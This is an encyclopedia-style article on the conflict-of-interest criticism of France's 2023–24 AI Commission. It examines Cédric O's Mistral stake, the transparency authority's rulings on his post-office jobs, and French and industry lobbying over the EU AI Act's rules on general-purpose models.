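# Conflict-of-interest criticism of France's 2023–24 AI Commission and its industry members

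## The AI Commission, its members and what they stood to gain

The AI Commission (Commission de l'intelligence artificielle) was a panel of fifteen experts that advised the French government on artificial intelligence from September 2023 to March 2024. Its members included two co-founders of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that builds the kind of model behind chatbots, and the chief AI scientist of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. During that period, the European Union was finishing its AI law, the AI Act, and France was pressing for lighter rules on the models that both companies make. Senators, journalists and campaign groups accused these members of a conflict of interest. They alleged that Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, had a private interest in the matters he advised on, that industry members used their access to shape France's position on the AI Act, and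 that they shaped the AI Commission's own report.

### Creation and mandate

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, promised the panel on 28 August 2023 at the Rencontre des Entrepreneurs de France, an annual employers' gathering, and installed it on 19 September. The press release from her office, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), described it as a committee on generative AI. It had six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the 2018 national AI strategy. The release listed three needs: training more people, investing so that French innovation could succeed abroad, and defining rules suited to each sector. Regulation and public investment were therefore on the agenda from the start, and companies that make AI models have a financial stake in both.

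Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot chaired the panel. Aghion is an economist who specialises in innovation, and Bouverot chaired the board of the École normale supérieure (ENS), an elite Paris university. Aghion said at the launch that they would study jobs, growth and inequality, and how industrial policy could close the gap with American and Chinese investment.

The word "generative" dropped out of the name sometime between the launch and March 2024. The final report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), uses the new name for the body from its creation, as does the Assemblée nationale's record of a hearing with the two chairs two weeks after they submitted the report. By the AI Commission's own figures, its members met weekly with fifteen supporting rapporteurs, for 23 plenary sessions in all, and held 600 hearings with experts and interested parties.

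### The fifteen members

The table gives each member's post as the prime minister's office described it in September 2023. The last column groups the members by their main affiliation at the time, which the official description left out for two of them.

| Member | Post in the official list | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist of innovation | Academia |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, ENS | Academia |
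| Gilles Babinet | President, Conseil national du numérique | Public advisory body |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google | Industry |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor, expert on a culture ministry copyright council | Academia |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer, Décathlon; co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group | Industry |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive, Dassault Systèmes | Industry |
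| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI | Industry (Renault) |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta | Industry |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder of Mistral | Industry |
| Cédric O | Consultant, former secretary of state for digital affairs | Industry (Mistral) |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director, Paris Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (PRAIRIE) | Academia |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary, CFDT Cadres | Trade union |
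| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership | Civil society |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher | Academia |

By official title, five members came from industry and five from academia. Counting O and Julia as industry members brings that group to seven of fifteen, the largest but one short of a majority. One member came from a trade union, one from civil society and one from a public advisory body.

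Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, also examined the membership. It found that industry was dominant and that no member specialized in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced systems from causing serious harm. Industry was the largest bloc, but "dominant" is too strong if it means that companies could outvote everyone else. The membership list supports the second finding, since no member held a post in AI safety, although Boujemaa's work on digital trust is close to the field.

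Whether a member's company made the large AI models that the European negotiators were arguing over also matters more here than its sector. Décathlon sells sports goods, Renault makes cars and Dassault Systèmes sells design software. All three use AI or build it into products, but none was known for making such models. Google, Meta and Mistral did make them, and the critics named the four members connected to those companies: Barral, LeCun, Mensch and O.

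Bouverot defended the composition by saying that most innovation in AI happens in companies. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who wanted industry excluded, since a panel without people who had built large models would have known less about them. The critics answered that industry expertise needed a counterweight. The official list gives them some support, because Salis-Madinier, Tisné and Bensamoun could speak for workers, citizens and authors, but nobody on the panel had the job of examining the risks of the models themselves. Bouverot's argument also does not explain why the government chose founders and executives as members, when it could have taken technical advice from people with no financial stake in the outcome or called the founders as witnesses.

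### The AI Act and the companies' stake in it

The AI Act is a European Union regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The original design sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few practices, imposed heavy duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and required little or nothing of the rest.

General-purpose AI models fit badly into that scheme. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission explains that developers train such a model, formerly called a "foundation model", on a very large amount of data and can then adapt it to many tasks. A language model breaks text into small units called tokens, assigns a probability to each possible next token and builds its answer one token at a time. The same model can help a meteorologist or screen job applicants, and its developer may not know which of these it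 is being used for.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, European legislators added duties for makers of general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are used, and stricter duties for models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), O told a French parliamentary committee of inquiry in May 2026 that a developer must seek authorisation above a certain level of training power. That overstates the rule, which requires the developer to notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks, but does not require authorisation.

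The CSNP (2024), an advisory body on digital affairs chaired by the MP Mireille Clapot, described French opinion as split between a camp that wanted very strong protection of individual rights and one that wanted minimal rules, so as not to hamper innovation and research. It thought generative AI had deepened the divide. A maker of general-purpose models has a clear commercial reason to favour minimal rules, though the strength of that reason varies by company.

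Mensch had a direct stake. He was chief executive of Mistral, which was five months old when Borne installed the panel and whose product was general-purpose models. Mistral would have to spend money and staff time meeting any legal obligations on such models, and it might benefit from any public support for French AI companies.

O had been an adviser to President Emmanuel Macron and the prime minister, and then secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. The chair of the 2026 committee of inquiry set out what followed: in April 2023 O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Public affairs is the side of a business that deals with government. O therefore held that role for about five of the six months in which he was also advising the government on AI. (The transparency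 authority had placed limits on his contacts with former colleagues, and his shares later became a subject of dispute in their own right.)

Hôtel de Matignon's list of members described O as a "consultant" and did not mention Mistral. His role as a non-executive co-founder of the company was disclosed in an undated biography from the Prairie Institute, the research centre that his fellow member Ryl directed. The biography also lists him as a board member of the data and AI consultancy Artefact and a member of the national expert committee. Someone who read only the government's announcement would have learned about O's public career but nothing about his current business.

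LeCun was a senior employee of Meta, which developed general-purpose models and released them for others to download and adapt. European rules on such models, and any exemption for open ones, therefore affected its business. Barral was in a similar position at Google, which sold both AI models and the cloud computing on which other companies run theirs. Neither had founded the company they worked for, and a French policy that favoured national champions could have hurt their employers. All four members had an interest in light regulation of models, but their interests differed on where French public money went.

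O has since argued that the computing threshold burdens small new firms but is no problem for a company like Mistral, which has raised a great deal of money. That may be true of Mistral in 2026, but in September 2023 it was itself a new firm.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

Article 2 of the French law of 11 October 2013 on transparency in public life defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which a public interest overlaps with other interests, public or private, in a way that could influence, or appear to influence, the independent, impartial and objective exercise of a function. The transparency authority (HATVP), which rules on the jobs that ministers take after leaving office, quotes this definition in its opinion on O's plans, *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022).

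Appearance alone can establish a conflict of interest, without proof that the person acted badly, gained anything or even noticed the problem. By that test, a chief executive who advises the state on rules for his own product is in difficulty before he gives any advice. But a conflict of interest is not in itself a crime. The penal code punishes a separate and narrower offence, the illegal taking of interest, which depends on what a former official did in relation to a particular company while in office.

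How the definition applies to a temporary advisory panel is less certain. Article 1 of the same law obliges ministers to prevent conflicts or end them at once. The authority was applying it to a former minister, fifteen months before the panel existed, and so did not have to decide whether advising on such a panel counts as exercising a "function". The members proposed measures and the government decided on them, which weakens the comparison with a minister or a regulator. But the government had appointed them to inform its decisions, and advice biased towards one company would defeat that purpose.

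The critics' charges also go beyond the definition of a conflict of interest, and each claim needs its own proof. Documents show that the four named members had interests. Proving that a member used an interest requires evidence of conduct, such as a meeting with a minister or an intervention in a plenary session. It is harder still to prove that the interest changed an outcome, because that requires some idea of what France would have done without that member. The government had been backing a national AI industry since 2018 and had its own reasons to protect a promising French company.

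Disclosure rules might have settled some of this at the time. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission describes its working methods under the headings of expertise, collegiality, consultation and independence. Its members sat "in a personal capacity", so Mensch did not formally represent Mistral, nor LeCun Meta. They claimed independence from the executive and the legislature, but not from companies. The account of their methods includes no duty to declare interests and no procedure for withdrawing from a discussion, and no published rule imposing either has come to light. Members may have stepped aside informally, but there is no public record of it. Critics therefore cannot point to a session in which Mensch or O argued for Mistral's benefit, and neither man can show that he stayed out of a discussion.

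Parliament asked more of Mensch and O when they appeared as witnesses. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence asked Mensch on 12 May 2026 to declare any public or private interest likely to influence his statements. It made the same request of O the next day, and he told the committee that he had co-founded Mistral and now ran another AI company.

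### Sequence of events

- **20 May 2022:** O leaves the government.
- **14 June 2022:** The transparency authority allows him to open a consulting firm, subject to reservations, its term for binding conditions.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **April 2023:** O becomes a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral.
- **28 August 2023:** Borne promises a committee on AI.
- **19 September 2023:** She installs it, with Mensch, O, LeCun and Barral among the fifteen members.
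- **December 2023:** The European Union's negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act.
- **February 2024:** O's role as Mistral's public affairs adviser ends.
- **13 March 2024:** The AI Commission hands its report to President Macron. On the same day the European Parliament votes for the AI Act.

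## Cédric O's stake in Mistral and the limits placed on him after office

For three years after leaving the government on 20 May 2022, O needed a ruling from the transparency authority before taking paid work in a company. The authority's June 2022 opinion on his consulting firm is the main document behind the criticism of him, but some accounts get an important point in it wrong.

### How the authority vets a former minister's job

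The former minister refers his plan to the authority, which has two months to reply. If it misses the deadline, the plan counts as approved without conditions, according to HATVP's *Rapport d'activité 2025*. The authority reviews only paid work. In 2022 O also asked about unpaid board seats at the foundation France Asie and the association SISTA, and the authority answered that it had no power to rule on them.

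The authority looks first for a criminal risk. Article 432-13 of the penal code punishes the illegal taking of interest with three years in prison and a fine of €200,000. A former minister commits the offence by working for, advising or investing in a private company if, in the previous three years, his actual duties included any of the following:

- supervising or controlling the company;
- signing a contract with it, or giving an opinion on one;
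- proposing official decisions about its operations, or giving an opinion on them.

The offence also covers companies closely tied to the one he dealt with, either through at least 30 per cent of common capital or through an exclusive contract. The three years run from the last official act concerning the company, not from the day the minister leaves office. The authority estimates the risk that a court might find him guilty, without deciding the question itself, and rules so as to protect him and his old ministry.

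The next test concerns the administration's independence and impartiality. Jean Maïa (2026), the authority's president, explains in *Douze ans au service de l’intégrité publique* that it covers a minister's conduct both in office and afterwards. The new job might suggest that the minister had favoured a company in the hope of being hired, or it might lead him to use former colleagues to gain access or confidential information. Since a law of July 2024, the authority has also checked for foreign influence.

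It can then approve the plan, approve it with reservations or refuse it. Of the 30 opinions it gave on former ministers' jobs in 2025, a tenth were refusals and more than 80 per cent were approvals with reservations. Reservations are therefore normal and do not imply that a former minister did anything wrong.

### The opinion of 14 June 2022

O's consulting firm did not yet exist when he asked about it, so he could not have supervised it in office. The risk lay in the clients he might take and the companies he might invest in, and HATVP told him to be especially careful with those in the digital sector. It approved the firm with four reservations. In his private work, O had to refrain from:

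- taking a stake, "through work, advice or capital", in any private company about which he had performed one of the official acts listed in article 432-13 during the previous three years, or in a company tied to it;
- providing services of any kind to the public accounts ministry until 6 July 2023, or to the economy, finance, local government and digital ministries until 20 May 2025;
- making any approach to those ministries, lobbying included, until the same dates;
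- making any approach to serving ministers who had been in government with him, or to former members of his own private office and those of the ministers he had worked under or alongside, if they still held public posts. This ban lasted three years from the end of each working relationship.

In paragraph 14, the authority only "suggests" that O consult it before taking on a client or buying a stake in the digital sector during the three years after he left office. In paragraph 15, it limits its approval to the activity O had described and requires him to refer any new professional activity during the same period to it.

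### Atos and Artefact

In October 2022 O asked to join the board of Atos, a large French digital services group. While he was in office, the state had awarded Atos subsidies for quantum computing in January 2021, for 5G and future networks that July, and for cloud computing in November. His department had made proposals and given opinions on this funding, and his staff had represented the economy ministry at the meetings between ministries. HATVP refused his request in its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) because it found a substantial risk of illegal taking of interest, so it did not need to apply the ethical test.

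The refusal appears to have survived a court challenge. Maïa cites a ruling of 20 June 2023 by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which upheld the authority's finding of risk for an unnamed former secretary of state for digital affairs. He had wanted to join the board of a leading company in the sector whose group had received state subsidies, details that fit O and Atos.

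A year after the Atos decision, O asked to join the board of Artefact, a data and AI consultancy. This time, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) approved the move, on condition that he did not approach former colleagues or the departments that had served him. The authority ruled out the criminal risk because O had attested that he had performed no relevant official act concerning Artefact. The same day, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) cleared him, on similar conditions, to join the strategic council of La Plateforme_Formation, a private technical college. In that case, the authority relied on its own inquiries as well as on what he told it.

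O wanted to join two digital companies, Atos and Artefact, as a director. In office, he had helped to decide on public money for Atos but, by his own account, had made no decisions about Artefact.

### The supposed ban on technology shares

A different account of the June 2022 opinion has circulated since the controversy began. According to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*, the authority had banned O from "lobbying or owning tech sector shares for three years". If that were right, owning Mistral shares would clearly breach the ban.

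The opinion contains no such ban. O could buy shares in a digital company unless he had dealt with that company, or one tied to it, in his official work. The three-year period and the reference to the whole digital sector both come from paragraph 14, which only suggests consultation. The mistake probably comes from reading that suggestion as an order. The claim about lobbying is also too broad. The authority barred O from approaching particular ministries and people, but it also reminded him that he would have to join the public register of lobbyists if his work made him one, which would make little sense if it had forbidden him to lobby at all.

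O also could not have dealt with Mistral as a minister. One of its founders told a committee of inquiry of the Assemblée nationale that they set up the company on 28 April 2023, eleven months after O left office. Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reported that the state investment bank Bpifrance took part in Mistral's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential. But those investments came after O's time in government, whereas the state had subsidised Atos during it. On the known facts, his stake in Mistral does not appear to constitute the offence in article 432-13 or to breach the reservation on investments.

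### A client of the firm or a new activity?

Whether O should have consulted the authority about Mistral anyway is less clear. If Mistral was a client of his approved consulting firm, Nopeunteo, or an investment made through it, paragraph 14 applied and consulting the authority was optional. If co-founding Mistral was a new professional activity, paragraph 15 applied and he had to consult the authority.

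The wording of the opinion gives O a good argument that his Mistral stake was not a new activity. He advised Mistral on public affairs, a service consulting firms sell, and held his shares through Nopeunteo. The authority had clearly expected the firm to take stakes in other companies, since it wrote a reservation about them, and paragraph 14 expressly mentions stakes in digital companies. If every such stake were a new activity, referral would already have been compulsory and there would have been no purpose in suggesting it.

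However, founding a company usually involves more than advising it or buying its shares, and O had described a consultancy in his request. His later requests also support the critics. In July 2024 he asked about an education company that he planned to create, run and own 49.5 per cent of. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) treated the plan as a separate activity needing its own approval. The authority's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) had already cleared his request to join the board of Solocal, a digital services company. That seat, like his posts at Artefact and La Plateforme, was non-executive, so his non-executive role at Mistral does not by itself exempt that company from the procedure.

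However, O was going to be chief executive of the education company, and the other three posts were seats on a company's governing or advisory body. The law covers paid activity "within" a company, so it would help to know whether O held a formal post at Mistral, and whether Mistral paid him personally, paid Nopeunteo for advice or gave him only the chance to own shares.

Treating Mistral as a client fits his advice and shareholding better than his role as co-founder. A cautious former minister would have asked for approval, particularly after the warning about digital companies and the refusal on Atos. None of these six opinions mentions Mistral. This does not quite prove that he never asked, because a request approved through a missed deadline would leave no reasoned opinion to publish.

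### Whom O could not approach

For the charge that O influenced policy, the restrictions on whom he could approach matter more than the supposed share ban. If he had asked someone for a meeting about Mistral in October 2023, whether the restrictions allowed it would have depended on whether that person had served in government with him and whether the authority had listed that person's ministry.

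| Person | Ban on approaching former colleagues | Ban on approaching listed ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Élisabeth Borne, prime minister | Applies: she was labour minister while O was in office | Does not apply: the list omits the prime minister's office |
| Bruno Le Maire, economy minister | Applies: he was the senior minister over O | Applies until 20 May 2025 |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, digital minister | Does not apply: he entered the government in July 2022 | Applies until 20 May 2025 |
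| Emmanuel Macron, president | Does not apply: the president is not a member of the government | Does not apply: the list omits the president's office |

The reservations barred O from approaching Borne, Le Maire or Barrot's ministry on Mistral's behalf. They did not include the Élysée, so on their wording alone he could have approached Macron, whom he had once advised, provided that no presidential aide involved was a former colleague covered by the ban. This gap is odd because the authority justified the restrictions by the risk of O approaching officials he had worked with as a minister, and the president has more influence over French policy than any of them.

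In all four examples, O makes the approach, whereas Borne's government appointed him to the AI Commission. French lobbying law counts only contacts that the lobbyist initiates. Maïa told MPs in March 2025 that this test is hard to apply when the administration invites views, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 54* (2025). The reservations on O are wider than that law, since they cover "any approach", with lobbying as one example. Even so, the French word, *démarche*, implies taking a step towards someone, and the reservations apply only to his private work. Members of the AI Commission sat in a personal capacity.

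Accepting the seat therefore probably did not count as an approach. The ban on providing services does not clearly cover it either, because the panel advised the prime minister, whose office was not on the list. But the invitation would not have protected O if he had used a meeting, or a conversation after one, to ask Le Maire or the digital ministry for something Mistral wanted. The government's choice still weakened the purpose of the restrictions, because the authority had tried to keep a former minister's business away from his old colleagues, and they gave him an official reason to meet them sixteen months after he left office.

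### What the shares were worth

The usual figure for O's stake, €23 million, comes from the French business magazine *Capital*. It is a valuation of his shares, not a payment he received.

When investors put new money into a private company, they agree on a price per share, which also gives existing shares a notional value. If *Capital* based its figure on Mistral's December 2023 funding round, which valued the company at about €2 billion, the figure implies that O held a little over 1 per cent. Because Mistral's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, he could turn his stake into cash only by finding a buyer.

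Mistral's value has since risen roughly tenfold. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised it, put its value at more than €21 billion after a funding round in September 2026. O's holding, if he has kept it, will have grown less in value, because each round creates new shares and reduces earlier shareholders' percentage of the company.

The distinction between holding shares and having sold them matters for any claim that O had already enriched himself, but it does little to answer the conflict-of-interest charge. A shareholder who has not sold can still gain or lose from rules that could change the share price.

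### The allegation of undeclared shares and the 2024 file

Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, was among the parliamentarians who raised O's ties to Mistral in late 2023. Digital Watch reported that they wanted transparency about his investments and questioned whether he should be advising the government. Barrot responded by citing the authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest. This was a weak answer on this point because the authority can assess only what people refer to it or what it discovers itself.

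Nobody now disputes that O had a stake in Mistral. Philippe Latombe, the MP who chaired the 2026 committee of inquiry, described it in open session, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. O is alleged to have failed to declare the stake, but whether that broke a rule depends on which declaration he is supposed to have missed. Ministers declare their assets and interests while they hold office, and Mistral did not exist when O was a minister. The AI Commission had no known disclosure rule. The remaining possibility is the duty to refer a new activity, which applied only if paragraph 15 covered Mistral. If it did not, O kept quiet about a stake that the public had good reason to know about, but he broke no rule that anyone has identified.

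In June 2024 Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* reported that the authority had confirmed opening a file on him. The news site added that O had founded Nopeunteo as early as July 2022 and was its only shareholder.

Opening a file does not mean the authority has found a breach. When it learns of facts that may amount to one, it demands an explanation, publishes a special report in the *Journal officiel*, the government gazette, and sends the report to the public prosecutor. It did this in 2018 in the case of Fleur Pellerin, a former culture minister. It is unclear how O's file ended. In the months after the news report, the authority approved his plans for Solocal and for the education company, and neither opinion mentions a breach. But those opinions were about the new jobs, so the absence of any mention does not clear him over Mistral.

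### Monitoring since 2025

The authority had limited means of checking whether O complied with the reservations placed on him. It could ask him for explanations and documents, and refusing to supply them is an offence punishable by a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. It had no legal right to demand information from Mistral or the ministries he was not supposed to approach.

MPs had already complained about the authority's reliance on what former ministers tell it. At Maïa's confirmation hearing in March 2025, the conservative MP Olivier Marleix cited a former prime minister who had joined the board of a company that sold a supercomputer to a public body. Marleix said the authority had accepted the former prime minister's declaration without checking it. The approvals for Artefact and Solocal fit that complaint, since in both cases the authority set aside the criminal risk based on O's attestation.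 Maïa promised proper monitoring of reservations.

In 2025, the authority set up a unit to search public sources, partly to check whether people comply with its opinions. The unit can find a new directorship or a company filing, but not a private call to a minister's adviser.

In his May 2026 report to the prime minister, Maïa said the legal tools for following up on opinions were insufficient. He noted that the authority cannot itself penalize someone who ignores a reservation, and he proposed giving it the right to obtain information directly from administrations and companies. Parliament would have to grant this right. With it, the authority could have asked Mistral and the digital ministry for records of their contacts with O.

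## Whether Mistral and Meta shaped France's position on the AI Act

In the second half of 2023, France and Mistral both tried to lighten the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. Critics say Mistral's lobbying produced the government's position. Ministers may instead have already wanted a French AI champion and needed little persuasion to defend one.

### Parliament's rules and the open letter

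On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that put duties on every maker of a foundation model, whatever its size. Developers would have had to register their models in an EU database, check their training data, and assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

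At the end of the month about 150 European companies replied with an open letter, warning that the law "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels, names O as one of the letter's three initiators, with René Obermann, chair of the aircraft maker Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the technology fund La Famiglia. O was therefore campaigning publicly against the new rules less than three months before the government appointed him to the AI Commission.

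It is harder to show that the letter changed French policy, because the government already had doubts. On 7 June, when Mistral was less than six weeks old, the digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, answered a question from the MP Portarrieu (2023). He said he, the prime minister and the economy minister wanted a fair balance between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation. According to AI Business' *France*, published before August 2023, Barrot had objections to the bill itself, and President Macron was among several French politicians looking for a middle ground.

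### Access in Brussels and at the Élysée

Just over two months after its creation, when it had 22 employees, Mistral met Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, to discuss generative AI. That summer it opened a lobbying office in Brussels with O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Such access was common for business but unusual for a firm so small and new. Corporate Europe Observatory calculates that companies and their representatives accounted for 78 per cent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023.

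Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Polu did not work for Mistral, and his remark, as quoted, does not identify the announcement, which could have been about funding or training, yet critics often cite it as proof that Mistral influenced the AI Act. The episode shows that the founders of small AI companies could reach the president and believed he listened.

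Corporate Europe Observatory goes further, saying O played an "outsized role" in forming the French position. It cites his closeness to Macron, but no specific conversation, message or draft. Its article also repeats the mistaken claim that the transparency authority had banned O from owning technology shares, which is a reason to check its account of him against other evidence.

### The French-German-Italian paper

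In October 2023, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Afterwards, Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". In November, the three governments circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules on foundation models. Under their proposal, developers would instead follow a code of conduct and explain in "model cards" how they had trained their models, according to Eulerpool's *Critical two weeks directional switches for Germany*.

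GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) reported that one member of the European Parliament called the paper "a declaration of war". Companies including Apple, Ericsson, Google and SAP signed a letter supporting the paper. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told the Italian news agency ANSA that a deal would depend on whether the Council, where member states negotiate, found "a sufficiently ambitious point of compromise", in the words of Briganti (2023).

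The lobbying behind the German position is better documented than the lobbying behind the French one. Corporate Europe Observatory published its research with two other watchdogs. The French Observatoire des multinationales investigated Mistral, and the German LobbyControl investigated Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, joined the full cabinet at a retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl also obtained the company's lobbying papers, which argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, an argument the German government also took up.

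A match between a company's request and a government's position does not prove that one caused the other, but no comparable Mistral document has surfaced to show even a match in France's case. Germany's role also weakens the idea that O's friendship with Macron explains the joint paper, since Berlin had its own start-up to protect. Italy's support suggests that the argument appealed to governments without a company like Mistral to protect, because the three watchdogs' summary names no Italian company. France may still have been the decisive partner, but the joint paper alone is not enough to establish that.

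### What the December deal kept

Negotiators from Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the adopted rules for general-purpose models with what each side had wanted.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding duties for all makers | Code of conduct | Binding duties in two tiers |
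| Risk assessment | All makers | No binding duty | Only makers of models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | Technical file and EU registration | Model cards | Technical file, with an exemption for many open models |

The adopted text also requires every maker to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training content.

Corporate Europe Observatory judged the three governments' campaign "largely successful" because the deal removed most of the binding obligations that Parliament had proposed. The law professor Philipp Hacker instead thought their opposition had very likely failed, since minimum rules for foundation models had survived (Science Media Center, 2024). At an earlier briefing, on the eve of the deal, an expert traced the likely compromise to a 28 November proposal by Spain, which then chaired the Council (Science Media Center, 2023).

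Both verdicts are fair, because they compare the deal with different baselines. The campaign probably helped to scale back Parliament's rules, but France did not get the self-regulation it had asked for. Macron's reaction fits that reading. In Toulouse days after the deal, he cited Mistral as an example of French promise, according to The European Conservative's *EU's AI Act Slammed As Innovation Killer*. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023) reported his warning that Europe would have to revisit the rules if it lost "leaders or pioneers" because of them.

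The companies were more content with the final AI Act than the president was. Arthur Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis said a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line".

### Which models the threshold caught

Much of the difference between Parliament's text and the final one comes down to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. Engineers usually estimate a model's training computation like this:

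training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, almost four times the threshold.

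Mistral's 2023 models were far below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations for training. Its first model, released that September, had 7.3 billion parameters and would have needed about 230 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold. Mixtral, released in December, used about 13 billion parameters for each token and would have needed about 130 trillion, more than eight times what Meta later used for Llama 3.1. Meta's main model in 2023, Llama 2, was also below the threshold, at an estimated 8 × 10^23 operations. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the threshold.

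So the deal spared both companies the stricter duties at first, though not for long. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and would have crossed the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations if trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used that year. Mistral has not published its token count, so it is unclear whether the model crossed the threshold. Mensch told MPs in May 2026 that the company was spending €1 billion that year on research and development and owned the largest computing cluster in France, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). With those resources, Mistral can train models well past the threshold, and its largest current ones probably exceed it. Mistral therefore had a reason in 2023 to fight a threshold that none of its models had reached.

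### The Senate exchange of December 2023

Twelve days after the deal, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly raised the matter with the government. The Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2023) records her saying that "we know" O and Mistral had used the AI Commission to influence France's position and weaken the European Commission's bill. She asked how a former minister who had joined a company with its own interests could sit on a body meant to inform public policy. She said the affair had shocked people within the AI Commission.

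Barrot replied that he would not want anyone to think private interests had dictated France's position. He said the government had listened to all parties and was guided only by the general interest. He then defended the policy as "radically favourable to European innovation" and as a way to escape dependence on the American technology giants.

Neither speaker offered evidence. Morin-Desailly cited press reports about O's shares but no meeting or document concerning the AI Act. Barrot did not name the people the government had consulted or explain how it had weighed Mistral's views. The timing also weakens Morin-Desailly's charge, because ministers were already worried about innovation in June and the AI Commission did not exist until September. Mistral more plausibly exerted influence through its direct access to Macron and European officials than through the commission's weekly sessions,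 so O's seat on the commission looks improper but perhaps not very important to the AI Act.

In her second turn, Morin-Desailly cited Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, who she said had declared that Mistral was defending anything but the general interest. Breton's view carries weight because he followed the negotiations closely, but he was also a party to the dispute, having championed the law. Brussels Signal described him and Macron as frequent opponents.

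Critics also raised copyright that day. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023), summarising a report by the news site Euractiv, described senators as unhappy with the government's protection of authors. Morin-Desailly told Barrot that the creative and media industries were counting on him. Digital Watch reported that Pascal Rogard, who ran a society of French playwrights and screenwriters, accused Barrot of failing to support culture and copyright. Rogard asked why France was siding with American technology companies, and argued that the EU's earlier copyright directive had not visibly harmed their business.

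That argument continued in 2026, when the French Senate unanimously passed a bill under which courts would presume that an AI company had used a protected work if there was plausible evidence that it had. Mensch opposed the bill on LinkedIn and said he preferred a tax, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). The International Publishers Association complains in *French publishers call for government support* that the bill then drew 110 amendments in the Assemblée nationale, most of them from Macron's allies.

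### Microsoft's investment

In February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models on its cloud. Jacobin (2024) noted that the investment was tiny compared with the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI, but that it undermined Mistral's image as a small European challenger to the American giants. France had defended lighter rules partly by appealing to the need for independence from those companies.

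The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Mistral and Microsoft had been negotiating their partnership while Mistral lobbied over the AI Act. People involved in the talks on the Act had told him that lobbying by Microsoft, Google and others eased off towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament then asked Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, in breach of rules on lobbying transparency. The European Commission also said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

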